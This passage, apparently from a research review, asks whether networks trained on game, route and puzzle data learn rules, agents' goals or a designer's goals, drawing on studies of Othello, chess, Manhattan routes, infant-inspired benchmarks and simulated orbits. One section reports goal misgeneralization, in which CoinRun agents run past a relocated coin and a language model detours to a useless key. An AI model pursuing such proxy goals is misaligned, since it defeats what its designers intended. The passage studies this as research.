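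Other researchers have probed game-playing networks for the networks' own plans, which a network can form without representing anyone else's aims. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found information about moves up to seven ahead in the chess network Leela. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports similar probes on an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban.

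*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) is the closest study to a probe for another agent's goal. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google trained networks from scratch to predict the moves of agents crossing a 7 × 7 grid. Each agent had to visit coloured cells in a set order built from four pairs of colours, and each pair counted as one subgoal. The data contained no labels for the agents' goals.

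Linear probes predicted the agent's current subgoal with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and 50% from the middle of the network onwards. Guessing among four equally common subgoals would get 25%. The 50% may be better than it sounds, since even an ideal observer can't know where an agent is heading when it has just set off. The probes' confidence in the correct subgoal did increase as the agent moved.

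Kobayashi and colleagues then froze the network's weights and, for each subgoal, trained one small edit to its activations. When they applied the edits in the right order, the network completed courses twice as long as those in training, with the subgoals in new orders. The cells and walls were in different places each time, so the same edit had to produce different moves. This is good evidence for the stronger claim that a network can represent a goal separately from the means of reaching it.

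The researchers used goal labels to train these edits, so the edits themselves may have supplied some of the ability. A second experiment makes this less likely. With the network frozen, a controller that received no labels learned to switch between edits almost exactly when the agents changed subgoals. It failed to learn this when the researchers trained it together with the network, which suggests that the frozen network had already organised its activations around the subgoals.

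These experiments did not require the network to represent what an agent believes. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network with a bottleneck for both desires and beliefs. In one test with unfamiliar combinations of beliefs, it correctly predicted agents' goals 51.9% of the time, compared with 43.6% for a network trained on the same labels without a bottleneck. Because those labels specified each agent's desires and beliefs, the result shows that such a representation is useful but does not show that it would arise from prediction alone.

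### The people who chose the games

The people who chose the training data for these studies had their own goals, which probes for players' skill don't measure. For example, Monroe and colleagues resampled their games to make every skill level equally common and left out moves made under time pressure.

The Google study has an even clearer example in a second version of the task, where a simulated four-legged robot walked between four locations, numbered 0 to 3. The training courses never went straight from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 3. The researchers withheld those steps because the test course was 0-1-2-3, and they wanted to find out whether the network could combine goals in an order it had not been trained on.

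Without an edit, the network went from 0 to 1 only 10% of the time. It may have learned that this step doesn't happen in the data, but that is a surface statistic. A designer who thought the step too dangerous for the robot would have left the same gap.

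## Training on purposeful, random and statistically matched streams

A gap in a stream can reflect purpose or accident. To find out what purpose adds, researchers can train similar networks on different streams from the same domain and compare what they learn. Several groups have done this with city streets, board games and tile puzzles. The purposeful data mostly come from agents inside the domain, such as taxi drivers heading for an address or chess players trying to win. The researchers measure how well each network learned the domain's rules.

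### One city, three kinds of route

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence consisted of a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end token. The transformers learned to predict the next token and never received the map.

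The researchers made three versions of the data. The first contained only shortest paths. For the second, "noisy" version, they randomly changed street lengths before finding the shortest path, to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks.

All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time, but this is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why with a tall version of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time without tracking the board.

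They therefore tested longer continuations. In their tests, a network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 0.01.

The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The legal continuations don't depend on how the taxi got there, so the network should accept the same ones after both routes. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network accepted after one route. The pair of routes scored 1 if the network also accepted all 30 after the other route, and 0 otherwise.

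The distinction test uses routes s₁ and s₂ that reach different states. Some continuations, such as "north, north, east", may be legal after s₁ but not after s₂. Let B be the set of the shortest such continuations, and A(s) the set that the network accepts after route s. Then

distinction recall = |B ∩ (A(s₁) \ A(s₂))| / |B|

Distinction recall is the share of real differences between two states that the network's predictions reflect. Distinction precision is the share of differences in the network's predictions that are real.

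Vafa and colleagues also tested detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, making sure that the taxi could still reach its destination.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
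| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on aimless routes did much better than the two trained on purposeful ones. The streams also differed in other ways, so this result doesn't show that purpose in the data prevents a network from learning the map.

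### Size, variety and the choice of test

The random-walk stream had about 31 times as many sequences as the shortest-path stream, and Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 1.5 billion parameters on it, compared with 89 million for the shortest-path stream. Size alone probably doesn't explain the result. The noisy stream was also more than ten times as large as the shortest-path stream, and its network had 1.5 billion parameters too, but that network did no better than the shortest-path network on compression or detours and only slightly better on distinction.

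Variety in the routes is harder to rule out as an explanation. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn or a loop, and some streets may not lie on any shortest path, so a network trained only on such routes gets no information about what happens off them. Random walks cover far more of the possible combinations of position, direction and destination. A fairer comparison would need purposeful routes that cover the city just as widely, such as those of drivers with many different aims.

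The tests also favour random walks, because the researchers generated the test routes by walking randomly backwards from the chosen state, so those routes resemble the random-walk stream more than the other two. The 0.01 threshold is a further problem for distinction recall. A network that had a perfect map and predicted shortest paths perfectly would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination. The test would count it as rejecting most of the continuations in B, so its recall would be low. The recall of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence that the shortest-path network lacked such a map.

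Evidence from the networks' activations doesn't depend on this threshold. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, tried to read the taxi's current intersection from each network's activations. They also edited the activations to represent a different intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the network then chose the correct turn from there.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
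|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where the edit worked in most cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |

This is much better evidence that the purposeful streams produced poorer maps. Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller network on random walks, with about as many parameters as the shortest-path network, and could read 99.7% of its intersections. That largely rules out network size as the reason for the poorer maps, leaving the amount and variety of the data as the remaining explanations.

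All three networks also contained what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When the researchers edited it, the taxi headed roughly in the new direction, with an average error of 26° for the shortest-path network, 23° for the noisy one and 18° for the random-walk one. So a network can represent the direction of a goal without a good map, and can learn to do so from wandering routes. But every sequence began with the destination, so none of the networks had to infer where the taxi was going or why anyone had chosen that trip.

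The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 is also misleading. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both routes. The errors came later, on long and unusual rides, when the network's representation of its position weakened and similar representations of other intersections interfered with it. As the researchers moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the network still represented its position correctly at the start of nearly every continuation.

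Two other studies address parts of the size problem. One, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), used the same random walks but trained the network to predict its next internal state as well as the next token. The map implied by the network's routes became more consistent, so the training objective matters as well as the stream.

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained each network on a million examples from 4 × 4 grids. One network predicted the steps of random walks. Another received a path that visited every square once and had to produce the shortest path between two squares. On 5 × 5 grids, the random-walk network predicted 98.3% of steps correctly, while the shortest-path network solved only 3.6% of paths from one edge to the opposite edge.

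The two networks also differed internally. By the eighth of its 12 layers, the random-walk network had stored its position well enough to complete loops perfectly after Baumgartner and colleagues erased the record of past directions. The shortest-path network depended on that record in every layer. When they trained it further with random walks as the context, it handled more varied grids but kept the same method.

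However, the networks didn't have the same amount to learn from, even though they had the same number of examples. The random-walk network trained on every step of a 120-step walk. The other network received a path but trained only on its answers, which averaged about four squares. The tasks also differed, since one network had to predict random steps and the other had to produce the shortest path. The result is consistent with random data encouraging better maps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of purpose.

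### Othello with equal numbers of games

Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello. They tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games of random legal moves. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, compared with 0.98 and 1.00 for the synthetic one. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of games without an illegal move, while the synthetic one completed 97%.

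The size problem is at least as serious here, because there were about 140,000 championship games and millions of synthetic ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of network on samples of different sizes from both collections. The table shows the share of illegal moves by GPT-2, an older language model design that they trained from scratch.

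| Training games | Championship | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% |
| Whole collection | 5.6% | under 0.1% |

When trained on 20,000 games, all seven model designs made fewer illegal moves if the games came from championships than if they were synthetic. Synthetic data gave better results only when there was far more of it. Purposeful games therefore don't seem to make legal moves harder to learn when the datasets are the same size.

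But this is again the weak next-move test, and Yuan and Søgaard tested each network on games from its own collection. Good players choose from a narrower set of moves, so a network can often predict a legal move by recognising a familiar position. The study didn't repeat the compression or detour tests at equal sizes, which would better separate the effect of purpose from that of size.

### Chess networks under attack

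In chess, the comparison at large sizes gave the opposite result. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained networks with 86 million parameters on random games and on games by people or chess engines. They tried to force each network into an error. Their attacker plays White and chooses the legal move after which the network gives the most probability to illegal replies. The attack succeeds if the network chooses an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game has ended. They attacked each network from 1,000 openings taken from its training data.

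| Training games | Moves in training data | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 48 million | 100% |
| 2 million random | 194 million | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 969 million | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality human | 37 million | 100% |
| 8 million with a strong engine as White | 642 million | 64.4% |
| 16 million human, from Lichess | 1,138 million | 48.1% |

The largest random and human datasets contain similar numbers of moves, because random games last longer. This makes the difference between 99.4% and 48.1% much harder to attribute to dataset size than the differences in the street experiment.

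Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network trained on Lichess games only appeared to know the rules better. Such a network concentrates its probability on the few moves a sensible player might make, which leaves an attacker fewer chances to elicit an illegal one, and it tends to bring the game back to familiar positions. To test this, they started games with random legal moves and used a version of the attack that considers only the single most likely illegal reply.

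| Opening for the Lichess network | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| From its training data | about 38% |
| 10 random moves by each player | 66.7% |
| 20 random moves by each player | 78.5% |
| 30 random moves by each player | 86.4% |

The same attack succeeded 97.2% of the time against the largest random-game network. So random openings removed most of the Lichess network's advantage but not all of it. (Karvonen's networks also got much worse after random openings, though he measured wins rather than legal moves.)

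The 97.2% figure also overstates how poorly the random-game network learned the moves. The network made an illegal move in 44.5% of the games, and in another 50.2% it wrongly predicted that the game was over. An early ending leaves no time for an illegal move, so the true gap in knowledge of the moves is uncertain and could be small.

The networks trained on 500,000 random games and 500,000 human games give the best comparison at equal size, and neither was clearly better. The strongest attacks succeeded nearly every time against both, so they couldn't reveal a difference. An attacker that moved at random succeeded in 95.4% of games against the random-game network and 82.3% against the human-game network. The order reversed when each network chose the moves for both sides and the researchers corrected only White's illegal moves. The random-game network then failed in 41.9% of games and the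 human-game network in 51.3%. On unseen games from their own collections, both networks made legal moves about 96% of the time.

In another experiment, Balogh and Jelasity kept the Lichess games but trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves in each position instead of predicting the player's move. This removes the players' preferences from the training target without changing the positions. The attack's success rate rose from 48.1% to 95.1%, roughly as their explanation predicts. But many networks trained this way failed mainly once games passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data, so the rise has at least one other cause.

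It is hard to say from these results whether random or purposeful streams teach the rules better, because the answer depends on the size of the stream and on whether the test puts the network in unfamiliar positions.

### When a probe finds an unused board

Balogh and Jelasity also trained linear probes to read the board from each network's final layer. A different attacker then chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. If the network chose its moves from that board, these errors should have led to illegal moves.

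The attacker made the probes less accurate, but against the Lichess network it succeeded in only about 6% of games, compared with 10.7% for an attacker that moved at random. Training each network together with its probe made the probe's readings of the board almost perfect but made the networks little or no harder to attack. The changes to the final layer that would have improved the probe's answers were nearly unrelated to those that would have improved the network's predictions.

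This is good evidence that the network doesn't use the board that the probe reads from its final layer, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't use a board at all. By its final layer, a network may have finished using the board and kept only a copy. Beckmann and colleagues could best read the taxi's position at layer 18 of 48, but their edits worked best at layer 11. Edits along a probe's own directions also work poorly, as Ehrlich and colleagues found with their automata. In the street network, those edits worked in at most 59% of test cases, while edits based on average activations at each intersection worked in 93%.

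An experimenter probing for a designer's goal should therefore try earlier layers and other kinds of edit before deciding that the network ignores it.

### A control that keeps the statistics

A random stream is a poor control for purpose because it differs from a purposeful one in many ways. A matched control stream is meant to have the same surface statistics and lack only the rule or purpose. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* describes one way to build such a control for a game of uncovering red tiles on a 7 × 7 board. Its "null" boards were meant to look like the originals but not follow the grammar of chains, trees and loops.

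The researchers first trained a small network on the grammar's boards. They hid one tile at a time, and the network learned to predict its colour from the other 48 with about 99% accuracy.

To make a null board, they filled a grid with red and blue tiles at random. They then hid one tile, asked the network how likely it was to be red, and recoloured it with that probability:

xᵢ ~ P(xᵢ | all the other tiles)

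They repeated this for every tile in random order, and went over the whole board 20 times. This procedure, called Gibbs sampling, gradually turns noise into a board that fits the network's predictions. The result may contain lines and clusters like those on the grammar's boards without forming a complete chain, tree or loop.

The researchers found no significant differences between the two sets in the balance of red and blue tiles, how often neighbouring tiles matched, or how often groups of three did. The sets could still differ on these measures, or on others such as how often a line runs the full width of the board.

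Twenty-five people played each set. They did better on the grammar's boards, where they uncovered fewer blue tiles than on the null boards. Separate agents, trained on each set for a million games with reinforcement learning, did better on the null boards. With an added layer suited to detecting local patterns, the agent did better than people on the null boards but still did worse than them on the grammar's boards.

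Psychologists call this a double dissociation, because each group did better on the task that the other found harder. If both groups had done worse on the null boards, those boards might just have been more difficult. The two groups' opposite results suggest that people and agents used different methods.

Changes in success rate over a game support this. On boards generated from the grammar, people found red tiles more reliably in the second half of a game, as they would if they first worked out the pattern and then followed it, while the agents found them less reliably. Some null boards also happened to fit the grammar, and people did better on those than on other null boards, but the agents did not.

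### Did the control favour the machines?

If the network's probabilities for every tile were exact, and every possible board had some chance of appearing, Gibbs sampling would eventually reproduce the original distribution, including its rule. The null boards can therefore differ from the grammar's only because these conditions fail. The network learned from complete boards with one tile hidden, but the procedure starts from random boards unlike anything in its training, so its predictions there depend on how it generalises.

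The null boards may thus contain patterns that are easier for another neural network to learn. If so, success on the null boards wouldn't show that the agents had failed to learn the rule on the others.

A later experiment makes this worry more serious. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) collected 4 × 4 boards from people. Each participant received a board with one tile covered and chose a colour for it so that a very simple rule could have generated the whole board. The board then went to another participant, who did the same for another tile. The researchers made matched boards with a network, as before, and trained an agent only on the boards from people.

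The agent still did better on the machine-made boards, which it had never trained on, while people did better on the human ones. An agent that had learned only statistics shared by both sets should have done about equally well on each, so something about the machine-made boards probably made them easier for it. The researchers acknowledge that these boards reflect the biases of the network that made them. One solution would be to build several controls with different kinds of generator and check whether the result holds for all of them.

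In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) extended the original study to eight rules, including symmetry, copied shapes, rectangles, crosses and zigzags. They called the matched boards "task metamers", after colours that look the same but differ in physical composition. They tested 800 people, 50 in each condition.

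Averaged over the eight rules, people again did better on the boards that followed a rule, and agents did better on the metamers. Three other types of agent, including a transformer, showed the same average preference for metamers. But the pattern didn't hold for every rule:

| Group | Result that went against the general pattern |
|---|---|
| People | No significant difference between boards for symmetry |
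| Original agent | Better on rule-based boards for rectangles and crosses |
| Original agent compared with people | No significant overall advantage on metamers, despite an advantage on seven of the eight |

The matching was also imperfect for the pyramid and symmetry rules, where some of the statistics differed significantly. The evidence therefore suggests that these agents tend to learn surface statistics, but not that they are generally unable to learn rules. The exceptions for rectangles and crosses matter most when planning a new experiment, because they suggest that the choice of rule can decide the result. A network might detect a designer's goal built on rectangles much more easily than one built on symmetry.

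### Adding descriptions and programs

Kumar, Correa and colleagues also tried to make agents learn more like people. They collected 9 to 12 written descriptions of each of 500 boards. A language model converted each description into a list of numbers, and the agent had to predict those numbers while it learned to play.

Training the agents with people's descriptions of the boards improved their play on boards from people and made it worse on the machine-made ones. Descriptions that a program wrote by listing the position of every red tile had a weaker effect. The difference seems to come from abstraction, since people could describe a whole pattern in a few words.

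Training with computer programs had a similar effect. The researchers used a system called DreamCoder to find short programs that draw each board by moving a pen around the grid. In one version, the system could save useful sequences of steps as new commands. Agents that learned to predict representations of programs from this version played more like people than agents trained with programs that used only the basic commands. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs in this version.

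For experiments on domain-trained models, the programs are more useful than the descriptions because they can encourage a network to learn compact rules without giving it any text, although the boards came from people. But a positive result would be weaker evidence about networks trained in the ordinary way, as it would be with a bottleneck.

### Rules without a designer

All of these experiments test whether a network has recovered rules: the street map in one case, the legal moves of a board game in others, and the pattern of red tiles in the rest. Any purpose in the data usually belongs to an agent whose moves the network predicts, not to whoever chose the data.

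The boards made by people most resemble a task designer's work, because participants chose tiles to satisfy an instruction. But the researchers tested how well agents uncovered the tiles, not whether the agents represented the people who coloured them or those people's goals.

None of these studies directly tests the effect of a designer's goal. To do that, researchers would train identical networks from scratch on two streams of tasks. A designer would choose the tasks in one stream to achieve a goal, and a process without a goal would choose the tasks in the other. Both streams would follow the same rules and have the same task frequencies, variety and total amount of data. The researchers would then test whether the networks make different predictions about the next task.

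A control for the teacher's purpose has to keep every puzzle intact and change only how the puzzles are chosen. The null boards are unsuitable because they remove the rule from the tasks themselves. Applying the procedure to the containment teacher's puzzles would produce broken frames and colour changes that make no sense. A network that did better on the real puzzles would have learned something about containment, but not necessarily about the teacher.

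The purposeful and matched streams can't share every statistic, because networks trained on two streams with identical statistics would differ only by chance. The experimenter has to decide which statistics to match, and should leave unmatched those that only the purpose would predict.

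## Held-out tasks on which intent and surface statistics disagree

Matching two whole streams is hard because they can differ in many ways. It is easier to build a single test task on which the intended rule and one surface cue give different answers. The rule and the cue agree throughout training, so a network could learn either, and its answer on the test task is evidence about which it learned.

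Suppose that in all the teacher's containment puzzles, the objects inside the frame happen to be smaller than those outside. "Recolour whatever is inside" and "recolour the small objects" then solve every training puzzle. For the test, the teacher puts a large object inside the frame and a small one outside. The network's answer changes the odds between the two explanations:

odds(rule : cue) after = odds(rule : cue) before × P(answer | rule) / P(answer | cue)

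If a network that follows the rule gives the right answer 90% of the time and one that follows size gives it 10% of the time, a right answer multiplies the odds of the rule over size by nine. But a right answer is evidence only against cues that would probably have led to a wrong one. A third network might recolour anything that has yellow cells somewhere above, below, left and right of it. That network would also get the right answer, so passing the test barely changes the odds between it and the rule.

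### Two toys that swap places

The psychologist Amanda Woodward used this logic with infants in 1998. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, always in the same place, until their looking times fell to a set level. The toys then swapped places. *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a version in which the hand next reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place.

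"It wants the bear" and "it goes to the left" predict the same reaches until the toys are swapped. After the swap, nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand went to the old place for the other toy, even though that movement was familiar. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so they had apparently expected the hand to go for the same toy. The effect was weaker in five-month-olds.

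Other infants saw an inanimate object about the size of an arm touch the toy, and they didn't show the effect. This makes it less likely that infants just remember which toy something touched.

The infants' looking times may still have a simpler explanation. In *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, nine-month-olds showed the usual looking times when they watched a non-human agent. But on the first test trial, they tended to look to the old location in anticipation of the agent, as if they had learned the place and not the object. They had also looked mostly at whichever object the agent was near, and an infant who has barely looked at the other object may stare at it later because it is new.

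Older infants do better at prediction. Krogh-Jespersen and Woodward (2014), in *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, tracked the eyes of 40 infants aged 15 months. The infants looked ahead to an object if they had seen a hand grasp it, but not if they had seen the back of a hand brush against it. Their predictions based on goals were also slower than those based on location. An experimenter testing a network should therefore record its predictions before the event as well as the size of its error afterwards.

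Psychologists disagree about how infants identify an agent's goal. *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* contrasts theories in which infants draw on their own experience of moving with theories in which they use visible cues, such as whether a thing moves by itself. A domain-trained network has no body, so it can use only visible cues. Hernik and Southgate designed a control for one such cue, efficient movement. One group of infants saw an agent go around a wall to reach an object, and another saw the same detour with no wall. The researchers predicted that only the first group would treat the object as the agent's goal.

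### Networks that take the infants' test

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns Woodward's design into a test for machines. A simple shape, the agent, moves around a grid seen from above. In eight short videos, it goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places, and the network receives two endings. In the first, the agent goes to its usual object in the new place, and in the second, it goes to the other object in the usual place. The network passes if its largest prediction error is higher for the second ending, so guessing would score 50%.

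The networks trained from scratch on 28,000 background episodes that contained only expected endings. In 10,000 of these episodes, two objects lay next to the agent, in varying places, and the agent always chose the same object. The training therefore included evidence that agents prefer objects to places, but only at shorter distances than those in the test.

In the benchmark's multi-agent task, an agent goes to the object that the first agent had avoided. This should be more surprising if the agent is the first one than if it is a newcomer. In the instrumental task, the agent has to fetch a key to remove a green barrier, and the network should predict that the agent will stop fetching the key once the barrier no longer blocks the object.

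Two later studies used newer designs. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) trained a video transformer. *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) trained IRENE, which receives each frame as a graph of objects and their spatial relations. For comparison, the last row shows a hand-built model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022).

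| Model | Preference (objects swap) | Multi-agent | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 26.3% | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| Recurrent network, predicts actions | 48.3% | 48.2% | 77.9% |
| Recurrent network, predicts video | 47.6% | 50.3% | 79.9% |
| Video transformer | 80.8% | 49.2% | 84.7% |
| IRENE | 48.5% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Hand-built Bayesian model | 99.7% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

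The 26.3% is more informative than the scores near 50% because a network that scores well below chance must have learned something that gives the wrong answer. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that this network had learned which location the agent goes to instead of which object. The two recurrent networks followed a third cue, predicting in about 70% of trials that the agent would go to the nearer object.

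The video transformer scored 80.8%, which rules out location and distance as its main cue. But its score hardly changed when Hein and Diepold gave it one of the eight earlier videos instead of all eight. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential part of that video came from its last two frames, where the agent arrives at an object. The network may have learned that an agent ends up beside the same shape as before. That cue still works after the swap and doesn't depend on how consistently the agent chose.

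The network's success on the instrumental task is even less convincing. The key was always next to the agent in the background videos but usually far away in the test videos. Even so, in 47% of cases the network at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would land on the key. It also usually predicted that the key would vanish on the first step, before the agent had collected it.

Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that IRENE can connect preferences to particular agents, because it scored 74.9% on the multi-agent task (79.4% in a second comparison). This is hard to reconcile with its chance score on preference. The two endings of a multi-agent episode show different agents, so a network could pass just because its errors tend to be smaller for newcomers. A control experiment in the same study supports this suspicion. When the researchers kept only the relations between adjacent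 things, which often left the agent unconnected to anything, the multi-agent score rose to 98.2%. The same network scored 49.8% on preference and only 31.7% on whether an agent takes an efficient path.

IRENE's results with barriers have a similar weakness. It scored 83.5% when the barrier blocked the object but 52.4% when the barrier blocked nothing. It may partly have learned to predict that the agent will go to the key whenever there is a green barrier.

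The hand-built model solves the tasks using built-in assumptions that agents have goals and act efficiently. It also receives object positions directly instead of from video, and Bortoletto and colleagues point out that its builders fitted its final judgements to synthetic data resembling the test. Its success is therefore not evidence that a network could learn these assumptions.

Infants are also an imperfect standard here. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) reports how 11-month-olds responded to the videos. In two experiments, the infants looked longer when the agent switched to a new object, but the results were barely significant (p = 0.040 and p = 0.049). On the multi-agent task, they showed no clear difference and, if anything, looked longer at the ending that the benchmark counts as expected.

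All these tasks concern the moving shape's goal. The designers' own goal was to make networks combine what they learned from separate kinds of episode, and no score in the table measures whether a network represents that goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same logic to agents. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles towards a coin. The coin was always at the far right of the level during training, but they put it elsewhere for the test. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This happened much less often when they had also moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

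They found a similar error in a game where an agent opens chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when the test levels had more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

These tests show which goal an agent pursues, not whether it represents the designer's goal. An agent that runs past the coin to the wall might, in principle, represent that its designer wanted the coin but still follow habits that its training rewarded. An agent that stops at the coin may have learned only that coins bring reward, in which case it would do the same if a random program had assigned that reward.

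The training levels also left the designer's goal ambiguous. A designer who wanted the agent to reach the end of each level, and put a coin there as a marker, could have built exactly the same game. So an agent that runs to the end hasn't necessarily misread its designer. Testing whether the network represents the designer would require having it predict the designer's choices, such as where the next coin will go once the far right of the level is no longer available.

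Passing the test also does not rule out reliance on other cues. An agent that reaches the moved coin may be following its colour or shape, or heading for whatever looks unlike the background.

The more recent paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that even a useless object can attract an agent. It tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, in grids where it had to reach a goal square. The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key.

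In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one passed over a key. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no preference between the routes. It reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%).

GPT-OSS-20B isn't a domain-trained model. It was trained on a great deal of human text in which keys are worth having, and the prompt explained what keys and doors do. A network trained only on grids would have to learn such an association from the grids, as the agents in Langosco and colleagues' key game did. The study also gives a reason to interpret failures carefully, since an agent may miss a goal because it lacks the ability to reach it, and behaviour alone often can't distinguish this from having a different goal.

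### Teaching a network something new

A researcher can also test a network by how it learns. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called the "inductive bias probe", which, unlike an ordinary probe, doesn't read activations. The researcher fine-tunes a trained network (trains it a little further) on a few examples of a new task. Many rules would fit so few examples, so how the network generalizes from them is evidence about what it has learned to group together.

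For Othello, they gave every possible board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tuned the network on some labelled games, had it label others, and repeated this with many random labellings. Let m_D(x) be the label the network gives to game x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) the board that x leads to. The two scores are based on

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

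R-IB is high if the network gives the same label to different games that reach the same board. D-IB is high if it tends to separate games that reach different boards. A network needs a high score on both, because one that labels every game 0 gets a perfect R-IB. In the published scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 and 0.624, while one that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict games therefore had not made the network more likely to use the board for a new task. Yet the trained networks' top predicted moves were legal about 90% of the time or more.

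Vafa and colleagues found that a better surface cue, the set of legal moves, explains much of this. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards alike. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves. Distinguishing between such boards would do little to improve a network's move predictions.

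The failure on the inductive bias probe seems to conflict with the earlier experiments in which editing an Othello network's internal representation of the board changed its moves. Both results could hold, because a network can use that representation to choose moves even if fine-tuning on a new task doesn't use it. Failing the probe is therefore stronger evidence about what a network will readily reuse than about what it represents.

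### Good orbits and nonsensical forces

The best-known result from this method concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

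where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them made physical sense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five left out distance altogether.

The test was somewhat unfair to the network because the orbits carry hardly any information about m₁. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law received the true masses. But a network that had learned about gravity should at least have found that the force weakens with distance, so the result is still good evidence that the network hadn't learned the law in a reusable form.

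In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated what would make the law emerge. They found that part of the problem was that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, which were unrelated to one another at the start of training. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these tokens with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to correct small errors.

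These changes improved the predictions but didn't produce Newton's law. What mattered was how many past positions the network could use.

| Positions in context | Force (probe R²) | Shape of the ellipse (probe R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's past path and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The network given only two can't fit an ellipse, so it has to work out the next step from the planet's current motion. The network with the longer context made better predictions, so nothing in its training favoured Newton's deeper law.

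The probe result for force is less impressive than 0.999 suggests. For short time steps Δt, a planet's acceleration is roughly

a_t ≈ (r_{t+1} − 2r_t + r_{t−1}) / Δt²

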